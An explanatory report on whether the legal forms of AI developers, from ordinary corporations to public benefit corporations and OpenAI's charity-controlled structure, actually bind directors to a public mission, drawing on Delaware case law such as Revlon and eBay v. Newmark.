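# Corporate forms for mission-driven AI developers and whether they constrain conduct

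## Who controls a company, and does the law make it put profit first?

Several companies that build advanced AI have adopted legal structures meant to make them pursue a public mission as well as profit. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a charity, and a charity still controls it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a trust the power to elect most of its directors. Both are now public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. Other developers, such as Meta, are ordinary corporations.

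These structures are meant to let a developer hold back a profitable but dangerous product despite pressure from investors and rivals. Whether they can do so depends on company law, because each structure starts from the ordinary corporation and changes a few of its rules. Most of the relevant law comes from Delaware, where OpenAI, Anthropic and most other large American companies are incorporated.

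### Stockholders, directors and officers

A corporation is a legal person that owns its own assets and signs its own contracts. Stockholders supply money in exchange for shares. They have a claim on whatever is left after the company has paid its workers, suppliers and lenders, so lawyers call them residual claimants. Delaware's statute gives the power to run the business to a board of directors, whom the stockholders elect, rather than to the stockholders themselves. The board appoints officers, such as the chief executive, to manage the company day to day.

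Two documents set a company's internal rules. The charter, which the founders file with the state, states the company's purpose and classes of shares. The bylaws cover procedure, such as how to call a meeting. Changing the charter normally requires a board resolution and then a majority of the stockholders' votes. Stockholders can change the bylaws on their own, and most charters let the board do so too.

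By default, each share carries one vote and an equal claim on the profits, but a company's charter can separate votes from profits. At Meta, publicly traded shares carry one vote each, while a class that only insiders hold carries ten votes per share. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder, therefore had majority control with 13.6% of the equity, according to *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024), a decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the trial court that hears many of the country's big company disputes. A charter can even create shares that elect directors but have no claim on profits, and Anthropic's trust holds such shares.

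Directors have power over other people's money, so the law imposes fiduciary duties on them. They must act with care and with loyalty to those they serve. In Delaware, they owe these duties to the corporation and its stockholders. Officers owe them too, and a stockholder who controls the company owes them in many situations. Lenders, employees and customers have to rely on their contracts and legislation.

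Judges usually enforce directors' duties leniently. Laster distinguishes the standard of conduct, which is what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, which is the test a judge applies afterwards. In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, Chandler (2010) described the usual test, the business judgment rule. Under this rule, a judge presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company, and leaves the decision alone if any rational business purpose could explain it. A plaintiff can overcome the presumption by showing, for example, that most of the directors had a personal interest in the outcome or acted in bad faith. The directors must then prove that the decision was entirely fair. When a board fights off a takeover or sells the company, judges apply a middle test, enhanced scrutiny, which requires the directors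 to show that they acted reasonably.

When directors injure the company, the claim belongs to the company, but a board seldom sues its own members. A stockholder can bring the claim on the company's behalf through a derivative suit, usually after persuading the judge that the board cannot assess the matter impartially. Any damages go to the company. Creditors gain standing, the right to bring such a claim, if the company becomes insolvent, because they are then next in line for what remains. Employees and neighbours never gain standing to bring a derivative suit, even if the board's decision has hurt them.

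### Three tests for any structure

A company can announce whatever mission it likes. When Google listed its shares in 2004, it displayed its motto "Don't Be Evil" prominently in the prospectus, and as ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) points out, the words had no legal force. Three tests help to tell a binding structure from a motto:

- What duty does it create, and towards whom?
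- Who can enforce that duty, whether by suing or by removing the people who neglect it?
- Who can change it, and by what vote?

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation owe duties of loyalty and care to the company and its stockholders. Stockholders enforce those duties in court or by voting directors out at the next election. Amending the charter requires approval from the board and a majority of the votes, so a founder with majority control can block any amendment and, with the board's support, pass most of them.

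Lawmakers can also change the rules for all companies. In a case about the investment bank Moelis, a Delaware judge held that agreements shifting control from the board to a stockholder conflicted with the state's company statute. The legislature then amended the statute to reverse the result, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) recounts.

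### What the courts have decided about profit

The most famous judicial statement that companies exist for profit is in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), a case about dividends. According to the opinion, in 1916 Henry Ford owned 58% of the Ford Motor Company, and the brothers John and Horace Dodge owned 10%. The company had just made about $60 million in a year and held more than $52 million in cash. It had paid $41 million in special dividends since 1911, but Ford said there would be no more. He cut the price of the car from $440 to $360 and planned to roughly double the main plant and build iron smelters on the River Rouge. He told the press that his ambition was "to employ still more men" and to spread the benefits of the industrial system as widely as possible. The Dodges asked for at least half of the cash surplus, did not get it, and sued.

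The trial judge ordered a dividend and barred the new plant. Kawaguchi notes that the Michigan Supreme Court upheld the dividend order on appeal but refused to block the plant. The court said that a business corporation is "organized and carried on primarily for the profit of ...", and that directors may choose how to pursue that purpose but may not change it.

Scholars still disagree about how much authority the sentence has. Rhee (2023) calls it gratuitous, meaning the court did not need it to decide the case. Roe (2021) points out that Ford had commercial reasons for his conduct, since the company had a highly profitable monopoly and needed a lot of cash for the River Rouge factory. Had Ford defended his policy on those grounds instead of presenting it as philanthropy, the business judgment rule might well have protected all of it.

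Delaware's Supreme Court went further in 1986, in a case Laster recounts about the sale of the cosmetics maker Revlon. Pantry Pride, a company under the investor Ron Perelman, made a hostile bid, an offer directly to stockholders against the board's wishes. As a defence, Revlon's board swapped some of the stockholders' shares for notes, a form of company debt, and the notes then lost value. The board next agreed to sell to a friendlier buyer, Forstmann Little, for $57.25 a share, when Pantry Pride's latest offer was $56.25. It gave Forstmann terms that hindered rival bids, and Forstmann promised in return to support the notes' value.

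The court held that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty. It reasoned that while a company carries on, a board may look after lenders or employees if doing so is rationally related to some benefit for stockholders. Once the board has decided to sell the company for cash, the stockholders will have no stake in its future, so only the price matters to them. The directors had become "auctioneers charged with getting the best price for the stockholders", and they had given up some of that price to protect noteholders.

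The clearest test of a company's stated public mission involved Craigslist, the classified advertising site. Craig Newmark, its founder, and James Buckmaster, its chief executive, ran it largely as a community service, charging only for job advertisements in some cities and apartment listings in New York. In 2004 the auction company eBay paid $32 million for 28.4% of the shares, including $8 million each to Newmark and Buckmaster. Three years later eBay launched a competing site in the United States.

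Newmark and Buckmaster, who owned all the other shares, retaliated. They adopted a poison pill, a plan that dilutes any shareholder whose stake crosses a set threshold, which made it harder for eBay to sell its stake as a block. They staggered board elections, so eBay could no longer be sure of electing a director. They also arranged a share issue that cut eBay's stake to 24.9%. They told the court that the pill would protect Craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths.

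Chandler, who then headed the Court of Chancery, cancelled the pill and the share issue but upheld the staggered board. He found no proof that the supposed culture produced value for stockholders, and concluded that the two men had adopted the pill to punish eBay. He reasoned that because they had chosen a for-profit form and accepted eBay's millions, they had to at least try to promote the company's value for all its stockholders.

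Chandler did not, however, order Craigslist to change how it made money, and the free advertisements continued. He observed that if Newmark and Buckmaster had been the only stockholders affected, there would have been nobody to object. A founder who never takes outside investors can therefore run a for-profit company for almost any lawful purpose, but may face a legal challenge once someone else holds shares and wants a return.

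James McRitchie, a stockholder in Meta, tried to use directors' duty to stockholders to serve public ends. He argued that directors should have to weigh any damage Meta does to the wider economy, because most of its investors own shares in many companies and bear that damage through their other holdings. His complaint cited internal Meta reports that Instagram worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls. It also contrasted the $5 billion that Meta said it had spent on safety with the $44 billion it spent on share buybacks in 2021.

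Laster took the allegations as true, as a judge must at that stage, but dismissed the case. He held that directors owe duties to stockholders as investors in the company the directors serve, not as owners of other investments. He doubted that making directors consider stockholders' whole portfolios would help the public, because an investor who owns all the firms in an industry gains if they cut output together and raise prices. He pointed to regulation as the way to address harm to outsiders. In his view, Delaware could not address it through company law, because companies that disliked the rules would incorporate somewhere else.

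### The sale of Twitter

Directors' duty to stockholders constrains them most when someone offers a high price for the whole company. *How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders under the Bus* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo, 2023) traces Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk began buying shares in January 2022 and held 9.2% within six weeks. In April he offered to buy the company. The board adopted a poison pill, which let it block him, and began negotiating once he showed he could finance the bid. The April 25 agreement let Twitter ask a court to make him complete the purchase. Technology shares then fell, Musk tried to withdraw, and Twitter sued. Just before the trial he agreed to pay the full price, and the deal closed in October.

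When Musk bought Twitter, the other stockholders received over $10 billion more than the market value of their shares before the deal, a mean premium of 38%. According to Bebchuk and colleagues, Twitter's board did not negotiate any protection for employees who might lose their jobs. It also did nothing to preserve the mission and core values that Twitter had professed for years, and did not seek informal assurances about them.

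Legal scholars disagree about whether Twitter's directors could have refused Musk's offer. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told ABC News that refusing would have violated their duties, even if they had considered Musk the wrong person to police the public square, because his offer so far exceeded their advisers' valuation. Bebchuk and colleagues argue that the Revlon rule applies once a board has decided to sell, and that until Twitter's directors signed, they could have kept the poison pill in place or made better severance pay a condition of the deal. There was no rival bidder waiting to take advantage of such a demand.

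Precedent partly supports Bebchuk and colleagues. In 2011 the Court of Chancery let the board of Airgas, an industrial gas supplier, refuse a premium offer that it sincerely thought too low. But that reason concerned stockholders' financial interests. After the Craigslist ruling, a board that thought the price generous but refused because it considered the buyer unfit would have had a weak defence, so Gadinis is probably right about the case he describes. The narrower claim that Twitter's directors could have bargained for their staff before signing is harder to dismiss. Even so, Bebchuk and colleagues do not argue that the directors broke the law, as *The Horror! The Horror!*, a lawyer's reply to their study, points out.

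### Should stockholders come first?

The economist Milton Friedman made the classic case for shareholder primacy, the view that directors should run a company for its stockholders, in the *New York Times Magazine* in 1970. He argued that executives work for the owners, so an executive who spends the company's money on a social cause is in effect taxing those owners and deciding how to spend the proceeds, which is a job for elected officials. He still expected executives to obey the law and ordinary ethical custom. A commentary on JD Supra offers a practical argument for the same side. It is very hard to define how directors should serve everyone with a stake in the company, even though it is easy to assert that they should.

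The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales answered Friedman in 2017 by pointing out that stockholders care about more than money. If a company's product does damage that no later donation can repair, its owners may prefer that the company never do the damage. Friedman's argument is also weak wherever legislation lags behind an industry, because it relies on government to set the rules.

In *The Shareholder Value Myth* (2012), law professor Lynn Stout argued that the business judgment rule leaves no enforceable duty to maximise profit, and that *Dodge v. Ford* is poor authority for one. She added that stockholders differ in how long they hold their shares, from a week to decades. She and Margaret Blair had earlier argued that boards should be independent of stockholders. In their theory, employees and suppliers put effort and skill into a company that they cannot easily take elsewhere,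 and they will hold back if stockholders can later take the gains. A board that mediates among all these groups encourages them to commit.

Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, rejected Stout's reading of the law in articles that Laster quotes. In 2015 he insisted that directors must treat stockholder welfare as their sole end and may consider other interests only as a means to it. He thought pretending otherwise was dangerous because it distracts people from the better remedy of regulating harmful conduct or giving the affected groups enforceable rights. By 2021 he was less confident in that remedy. He wrote that corporate power was itself weakening the political process, and he called for wider use of public benefit corporations.

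Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita doubt that directors would use extra discretion well. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), they argued that directors and executives have incentives to serve stockholders and themselves, so promises to serve others mostly shield managers from criticism and delay regulation. The Twitter sale fits their argument and is hard to reconcile with Blair and Stout's theory, which implies that a board selling its company will look after the staff.

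Critics replied that the Twitter case proves less than it seems to. Hinks (2023), in *Threat to stakeholder governance from Twitter sale ‘overstated’*, reports the view of academics and other experts that stakeholders will always come second while the law puts stockholders first. That view implies changing the law before giving up on directors. But Bebchuk and colleagues cite evidence against this reply from an earlier study, which two of them co-wrote, of more than 100 companies acquired between 2000 and 2019. All were covered by state statutes that expressly let directors consider employees and other groups, yet the directors generally disregarded those groups when they negotiated the sale. These statutes only gave directors permission, however, so the study doesn't show what they would do under an enforceable obligation.

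### How cautious an ordinary company can be

Directors of an ordinary corporation have some freedom in how they pursue profit. Delaware law sets no fixed investment horizon, so they may plan for the long term. They may also treat other people well as a means to lasting value. Laster gives the example of a company that was about to sell one of its businesses at a price that would yield about $700 a share. Before the sale closed, it used a contractual right to buy out its retirees' shares at $162.46 each, which left $60 million more for the remaining shareholders. The Delaware Supreme Court found no breach of duty. Laster adds that the directors could also have lawfully let the retirees keep their shares, on the theory that current employees would notice and work harder.

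The same reasoning covers much safety work. A board that delays an AI model, pays for months of extra testing or turns away a risky customer can argue that an accident would bring lawsuits, new regulation and a loss of trust. Laster himself wrote that directors who let their company become a pariah by harming the wider economy will not create durable value. A director who knowingly has the company break the law for profit is also disloyal, however much the profit exceeds the fine. So an ordinary company's board already has a duty to comply with any statute that requires a safety measure.

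Founders who want more can write it into an ordinary corporation's charter. Laster describes three ways to do this: a narrow statement of purpose, a limit on the powers of the company or its directors, and a clause that redirects the directors' duties. He suggested these while dismissing McRitchie's claim and did not rule on an actual charter, so a founder who used them would be relying on his well-informed view.

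A board's freedom to be cautious ends when caution would cost stockholders more than it could ever return to them, because most of the harm would fall on outsiders. An ordinary board cannot then openly put the outsiders first if a stockholder objects. Even before that point, it has no obligation to be more careful than legislation requires. The business judgment rule protects a board that rushes a launch as much as one that delays it, and stockholders who dislike the delay can elect other directors. A special corporate form is worthwhile only if it changes one of those facts, by requiring caution even when it is unprofitable, by letting someone other than the stockholders insist on it, or by keeping the directors who choose it in office.

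## Which legal forms do leading AI developers use, and why did they choose them?

Most leading AI developers are ordinary companies whose directors answer to stockholders. Of the twelve in the table below, only three have publicly taken on a legally binding public purpose: OpenAI, Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up that OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati launched in 2025. All three are public benefit corporations (PBCs).

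OpenAI and Anthropic choose directors differently. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation, a charity with 26% of the company's equity, can appoint and remove every director. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects four of the seven directors, and the founders control the vote for the other three. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company's public offering in November, states that an entity owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters.

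xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has been part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. Musk expected to hold about 82.4% of the votes after SpaceX's own share sale, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That is enough to elect the whole board.

| Developer (late 2026) | Legal form | Who elects the board | Binding public purpose? | Who could enforce it |
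|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware PBC under a nonprofit parent | The OpenAI Foundation | Yes | Attorneys general of California and Delaware; the Foundation, by replacing directors; larger stockholders, by suing |
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC with publicly traded shares | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority; the founders control the vote for the rest | Yes | The trust, by replacing its directors; larger stockholders, by suing |
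| Google DeepMind | Unit of Google, whose parent Alphabet is an ordinary Delaware corporation | Alphabet's stockholders; its two founders hold about half the votes | No | – |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Stockholders; Mark Zuckerberg has majority control | No | – |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary Texas corporation | Musk | No | – |
| Microsoft | Ordinary Washington State corporation | Stockholders, with one vote per share | No | – |
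| Mistral | Private French company | Shareholders, under a private agreement | Only a general duty in French law | No designated enforcer |
| Safe Superintelligence | Private American corporation | Private | None announced | – |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Private PBC | Private; Murati reportedly had a deciding vote on the board in 2025 | Yes | Larger stockholders, by suing |
| DeepSeek | Private Chinese company | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has control | Only a general duty in Chinese law | No designated enforcer |
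| Alibaba | Cayman Islands company with publicly traded shares | Stockholders, but a partnership of senior managers nominates a majority | No | – |
| Zhipu | Chinese joint-stock company with shares traded in Hong Kong | Stockholders | Only a general duty in Chinese law | No designated enforcer |

Publicly traded companies have to disclose their charters and their largest voting shareholders. Private companies can keep confidential the agreements that allocate board seats, so outsiders learn about them mainly from the press and investors. In September 2025, for instance, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML (2025) announced that it was investing €1.3 billion in Mistral. ASML received an 11% stake and a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, according to Invezz's *Mistral AI secures €1.7 billion as ASML becomes top backer* (2025).

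On its website, Mistral AI gives its mission as making frontier AI "open to all". Like Google's "Don't Be Evil", this statement doesn't legally bind the company's managers. French law requires the managers of every company to consider the social and environmental effects of its business, and China's company statute has similar language. But these duties are too general to commit a developer to any particular caution about AI.

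Safe Superintelligence stands out in the table because it reportedly has a conventional for-profit structure, even though its sole aim is to build a safe superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024. Its founders said at the launch that their business model would insulate safety work from short-term commercial pressure. They planned to sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence and to rely on investors willing to wait. That can work without any special legal form as long as the founders keep control and the money lasts.

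### DeepMind's attempt at independence

DeepMind's founders sold the London laboratory to Google in 2014, and the laboratory's managers later negotiated for more independence. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) relays a Wall Street Journal report that their proposals included a partial spin-off and a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. According to the Journal, they argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were working on. Google's parent, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021, leaving an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives to review DeepMind's work.

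DeepMind's managers had little bargaining power because the company was a wholly owned subsidiary. The sole stockholder of such a company appoints the directors and can refuse any change to the charter, so the managers could only request changes or resign.

Google brought DeepMind closer to the rest of the company in 2023 by combining it with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. In its accounts for 2024, the British subsidiary, DeepMind Technologies Limited, gave its mission as building AI responsibly "to benefit humanity" and described its business as research and development for other companies in the group.

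In August 2026 co-founder Demis Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind and became Alphabet's chief scientist. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Workers told Fortune (2026) that a "background pressure" was moving things from London to Google's California headquarters, and one engineer said the company had been shifting reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. A Google spokesperson denied that power was moving and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Even if that is accurate, Google can withdraw the autonomy at any time, which the founders had hoped to prevent.

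### xAI's year as a benefit corporation

xAI took on a special form at birth and gave it up about a year later. Nevada's business portal, SilverFlume (2023), gives its formation date as March 9, 2023. Musk set it up as a benefit corporation, Nevada's counterpart to the Delaware PBC, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". As The Decoder explains, Nevada law required an outside assessment of its progress and a public report every year.

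xAI did not deliver those reports, and by May 2024 it had dropped the status, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relays an investigation of state records by the broadcaster CNBC. At the time Musk was in litigation with OpenAI, which he accused of abandoning its charitable mission. Even his own lawyer seems to have missed the change. In May 2025 the lawyer, Marc Toberoff, was still calling xAI a public benefit corporation, and Fortune (2025) described it as one in the same month.

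A month after dropping its public benefit corporation status, xAI began using dozens of gas turbines to power its data centre in Memphis. xAI and its supplier had promised pollution controls, but these were not in place when CNBC published its report. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued over alleged violations of the Clean Air Act.

Keeping its benefit status would probably not have stopped xAI from using the turbines. A Nevada benefit corporation's purpose can be enforced mainly by its own stockholders and directors, and Musk controlled xAI. A pollution statute was more useful to Memphis residents because it let outsiders sue.

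SpaceX, which now owns xAI, also says it has a mission, to "extend the light of consciousness to the stars" (Fortune, 2026), but this mission does not give it a legal duty to the public.

### Harm to outsiders

Anthropic has given the fullest public explanation for choosing a special legal form. In 2023 it argued that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain for terms that account for the harm a company's conduct does them, but the general public cannot. Economists call a transaction's effects on people outside it externalities. Anthropic expected AI to produce unusually large ones, including national security risks and economic disruption, and thought legislation had not caught up.

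Anthropic also argued that, under company law, the usual pressures on directors, including pay in shares, all favour stockholders. Public benefit corporation (PBC) status would permit its board to weigh harm to the public but would not make the board accountable to the public, so the company created its trust to provide that accountability. Its example was making sure that executives had reason to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of putting being first to market above everything else.

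This reading of the law is sound, and the timing suggests that Anthropic's founders meant what they said. They wrote an early version of the trust into their first investment documents in 2021, about two years before they released Claude, when they had no public scandal to answer or product reputation to rescue.

Still, large externalities cannot explain which developers adopt a special form, because Google, Meta and Microsoft build similar technology and have kept ordinary structures. The founders' beliefs and timing matter. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all first chose their form when few or no outside investors had to agree. Alphabet would have to persuade stockholders who bought shares in an ordinary company, and DeepMind's managers could not persuade Alphabet to accept a special form for DeepMind.

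### Fear of concentrated power

OpenAI's founders worried less about externalities than about who would control the technology. When they announced the organisation in December 2015, they said that not needing to earn a financial return would let it focus on benefiting humanity. In a private email from May 2015, which later came out in litigation, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Musk that if somebody was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that the technology could belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit, while the staff were paid as they would be at a start-up.

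Musk soon doubted the nonprofit form. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) quotes a 2016 email in which Musk worried that DeepMind was moving very fast and that OpenAI would not catch up. He wrote that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move" because there was less sense of urgency. He later sought a majority of the board seats and 51% of the shares in a proposed for-profit arm. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, refused, and Musk left in February 2018.

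Sutskever and Brockman emailed Musk their objection in September 2017. They reminded him that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an AI dictatorship, and said it made no sense to create a structure in which he could become the dictator if he chose.

These emails are better evidence than a press release because the founders were arguing with one another, not addressing the public. By refusing Musk, the other founders risked losing a donor who contributed about $38 million in the early years. But they also stayed in charge, so the refusal served both their principles and their interests. The fear of concentrated power explains only why OpenAI's founders wanted a charity in control. It doesn't explain the choice of a PBC well, because that form changes what directors must consider but not who holds the votes, so Musk could run xAI as a benefit corporation and keep control of it.

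### Raising money and keeping control

By 2019, OpenAI's reasons for choosing a legal form were largely financial. It said it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and that no existing legal structure struck the right balance between raising capital and serving its mission. A charity cannot sell shares to investors or give them to employees. OpenAI therefore created a for-profit arm that offered both groups a capped return, and kept the charity in control.

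In 2025 OpenAI moved closer to being an ordinary company. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025) describes the new public benefit corporation (PBC) as meant to appeal more to investors. That May, Fortune reported Altman as saying that raising money would "maybe be easier" if OpenAI were a "fully normal company".

Anthropic's PBC status may have the opposite effect, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that it could lead some investors to discount the stock. The two assessments are compatible because OpenAI was moving away from charity law, while Anthropic's investors were comparing it with ordinary companies. The discount, if there is one, seems tolerable, since Google will invest in Discovery Loop, a PBC that its departing chief scientist Jeff Dean is starting, according to Axios.

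Critics saw OpenAI's proposed restructuring as a way out of its obligations. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* told the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the plan would end their power to protect OpenAI's charitable purpose on the public's behalf. OpenAI then announced in May 2025 that the charity would stay in control. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the final settlement gives stronger protection than earlier proposals, which would have left the charity mainly handing out grants. This sequence supports the critics' view that OpenAI wanted a more conventional structure than it got, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's leaders wanted to abandon the mission, since they could sincerely have believed that it needed more money than a charity could raise.

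Founders do not need a PBC, or a public purpose, to keep control while raising money. They can do so through the kinds of shares their companies issue. Zuckerberg and Musk keep control of ordinary corporations through shares with extra votes. Anthropic's founders will keep their 50.1% through a special share that carries no claim on profits. The company has also issued Class N stock, which lacks ordinary voting rights, mainly to strategic business partners.

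### Protection from lawsuits

A more sceptical explanation is that a broad purpose protects directors. If a board may balance profits against the public good, it can defend almost any decision as a reasonable balance. Bebchuk and Tallarita's criticism that stakeholder governance mostly shields managers would then also apply to PBCs. Anthropic comes close to admitting part of this when it says PBC status gives its board "legal latitude" to weigh the effects of decisions such as deploying a particular AI system.

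PBC status protects directors less than it seems to, because the business judgment rule already covers most cautious decisions. It adds the most protection when directors openly give up money for the public's benefit or when someone makes a high offer for the company. Directors who expect to face those choices have a legitimate reason to want the protection, but it also covers those who merely want to avoid criticism, and outsiders can't tell the two groups apart from the legal form alone.

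### Recruiting and reputation

A public mission may attract researchers who could earn well anywhere, but a charity has trouble paying them. Altman suggested start-up-like pay in 2015, which shows that OpenAI's founders saw this problem before they had hired anyone. A PBC can offer both a mission and shares, so it is probably better for recruiting than either a charity or an ordinary company.

There is little direct evidence that researchers choose employers by legal form. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold, recently left for Anthropic with two other AlphaFold veterans. Fortune mentions their departure when discussing the pressure on DeepMind's London office, but does not attribute the move to Anthropic's structure.

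There is better evidence that the label can improve a company's reputation while requiring little of the company. Toberoff used the label to present xAI as a company founded to help accelerate scientific research, a year after xAI had given up the status and its duties. The change was on the public record in Nevada throughout that year, but the press did not notice until CNBC checked.

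## Can a charity control the AI company it owns?

Of the developers in the table above, only OpenAI has a board appointed entirely by a charity. The charity, the OpenAI Foundation, can also block the release of a model it considers unsafe. But nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board, and outsiders know little about how the Foundation has used its powers.

### What charity law requires

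A charity's directors owe duties of care and loyalty, as company directors do. Because a charity has no stockholders, they owe their loyalty to its stated purpose and to the people it exists to help. They may pay staff well and run a business, but they may not distribute the profits to insiders or replace the charity's purpose with one they prefer.

The charity's assets must also stay dedicated to its purpose. Its directors can sell a building or a subsidiary at a fair price if they use the proceeds for the same purpose, and if the charity closes, any remaining assets normally go to another charity. OpenAI's charity had an unusual asset, its control of the company. Before giving up that control, its directors needed a fair price and a good explanation of how the mission would fare without it.

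These duties are hard to enforce. Nobody owns a charity, so nobody has a stockholder's financial reason to sue, and its beneficiaries are often too scattered to organise. If any member of the public could sue, a charity might spend much of its money on lawyers. American states therefore leave enforcement mainly to their attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers. A charity's own directors can usually sue as well, and California's attorney general can authorise a private person to bring a case in the state's name. Donors generally cannot sue unless they attached conditions to their gifts.

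The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise OpenAI's charity, Delaware's because the charity is incorporated there and California's because it operates and holds assets there. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). One group of nonprofits argued that California could make OpenAI give billions of dollars in assets to other charities, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*.

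### How OpenAI's charity nearly lost control

OpenAI's founders set it up as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 OpenAI created a capped-profit company, with the nonprofit in control of its management. The nonprofit's board used that power in November 2023 to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, but he returned within days.

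In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the charity's control of the business. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, while the charity would own a minority stake and pursue projects in areas such as health care and education. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review that October, when news of the plan emerged. Her office hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

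OpenAI gave up this plan in May 2025, partly because of prompting from Jennings and Bonta, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. The office is describing its own success, but its account is plausible because either attorney general could have gone to court to block the deal.

The recapitalization followed in October. Bonta's office signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and Jennings issued a statement of no objection on largely the same conditions. Bonta said he had secured concessions ensuring that charitable assets would be used for their intended purpose and that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

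Not For Private Gain, the coalition that had written to both attorneys general to oppose the plan, judged the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan but a significant downgrade from the charity's earlier control (*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025). The table is based on the coalition's comparison.

| | Structure of 2019–2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Recapitalization of October 2025 |
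|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| What does the charity control? | The company's management | Only a minority stockholder's votes | Appointment of directors, and safety and security decisions |
| What can attorneys general oversee? | The company's management, through the charity | The separate charity, but not the company | The charity's use of its control, and OpenAI's compliance with the conditions |
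| Does the charity have a special right to govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |

The attorneys general can now supervise less of the company's business because the charity controls less of it. But they have specific promises to enforce, and a breach of these is easier to prove than a breach of a general duty to serve humanity.

### Who chooses the company's directors

The Foundation can appoint and remove the PBC's directors through a special class of OpenAI shares, Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), no other stockholder can appoint a director. The PBC's mission must be identical to the Foundation's, and the Foundation must approve any change to it.

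Other stockholders can also remove directors, by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain points out that investors could use this power against a director who seemed too attached to the mission. This would be difficult, because if votes follow equity and the Foundation votes its 26% against the removal, about 90% of the remaining votes would have to support it. Even if they succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

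The bigger weakness is that the two boards have almost the same members. As the PBC's board, they must consider stockholders' financial interests in most decisions, but as the Foundation's board, they must serve only the mission. If the PBC's board approved a reckless product, the Foundation could not punish it unless some of the nine shared directors voted to remove themselves or one another. The memorandum requires annual training for these directors on their separate duties, which may help them notice a conflict but does not remove it.

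Shared directors learn about the company's plans first-hand, which may make the Foundation harder to mislead. But the Foundation then depends on the same people to make a decision and to judge it afterwards.

To reduce the overlap, the memorandum required that within a year at least two directors serve only on the Foundation's board. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), was the only such director until September 2026, when the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. His appointment met the requirement several weeks early. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page by critics, accurately calls this the bare minimum, but the attorneys general had agreed to that minimum.

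A majority of the PBC's directors must also be independent, which means they can't be employees or managers, or have a relationship that could compromise their judgment. The PBC's own board decides who qualifies. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so OpenAI meets the employment part of the test, but whether it meets the part about relationships is more doubtful. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares in the chip company Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract. These ties give some directors a personal interest in OpenAI's spending or growth, though they do not prove that anyone acted improperly.

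### When only the mission may count

The most demanding condition in the PBC's charter requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not stockholders' financial interests or "any other interest". The rule also covers SSC members' decisions.

OpenAI's directors can delay a dangerous model even if the delay costs investors billions of dollars. Unlike an ordinary company's directors, they don't have to justify the delay as serving stockholders' long-term interests.

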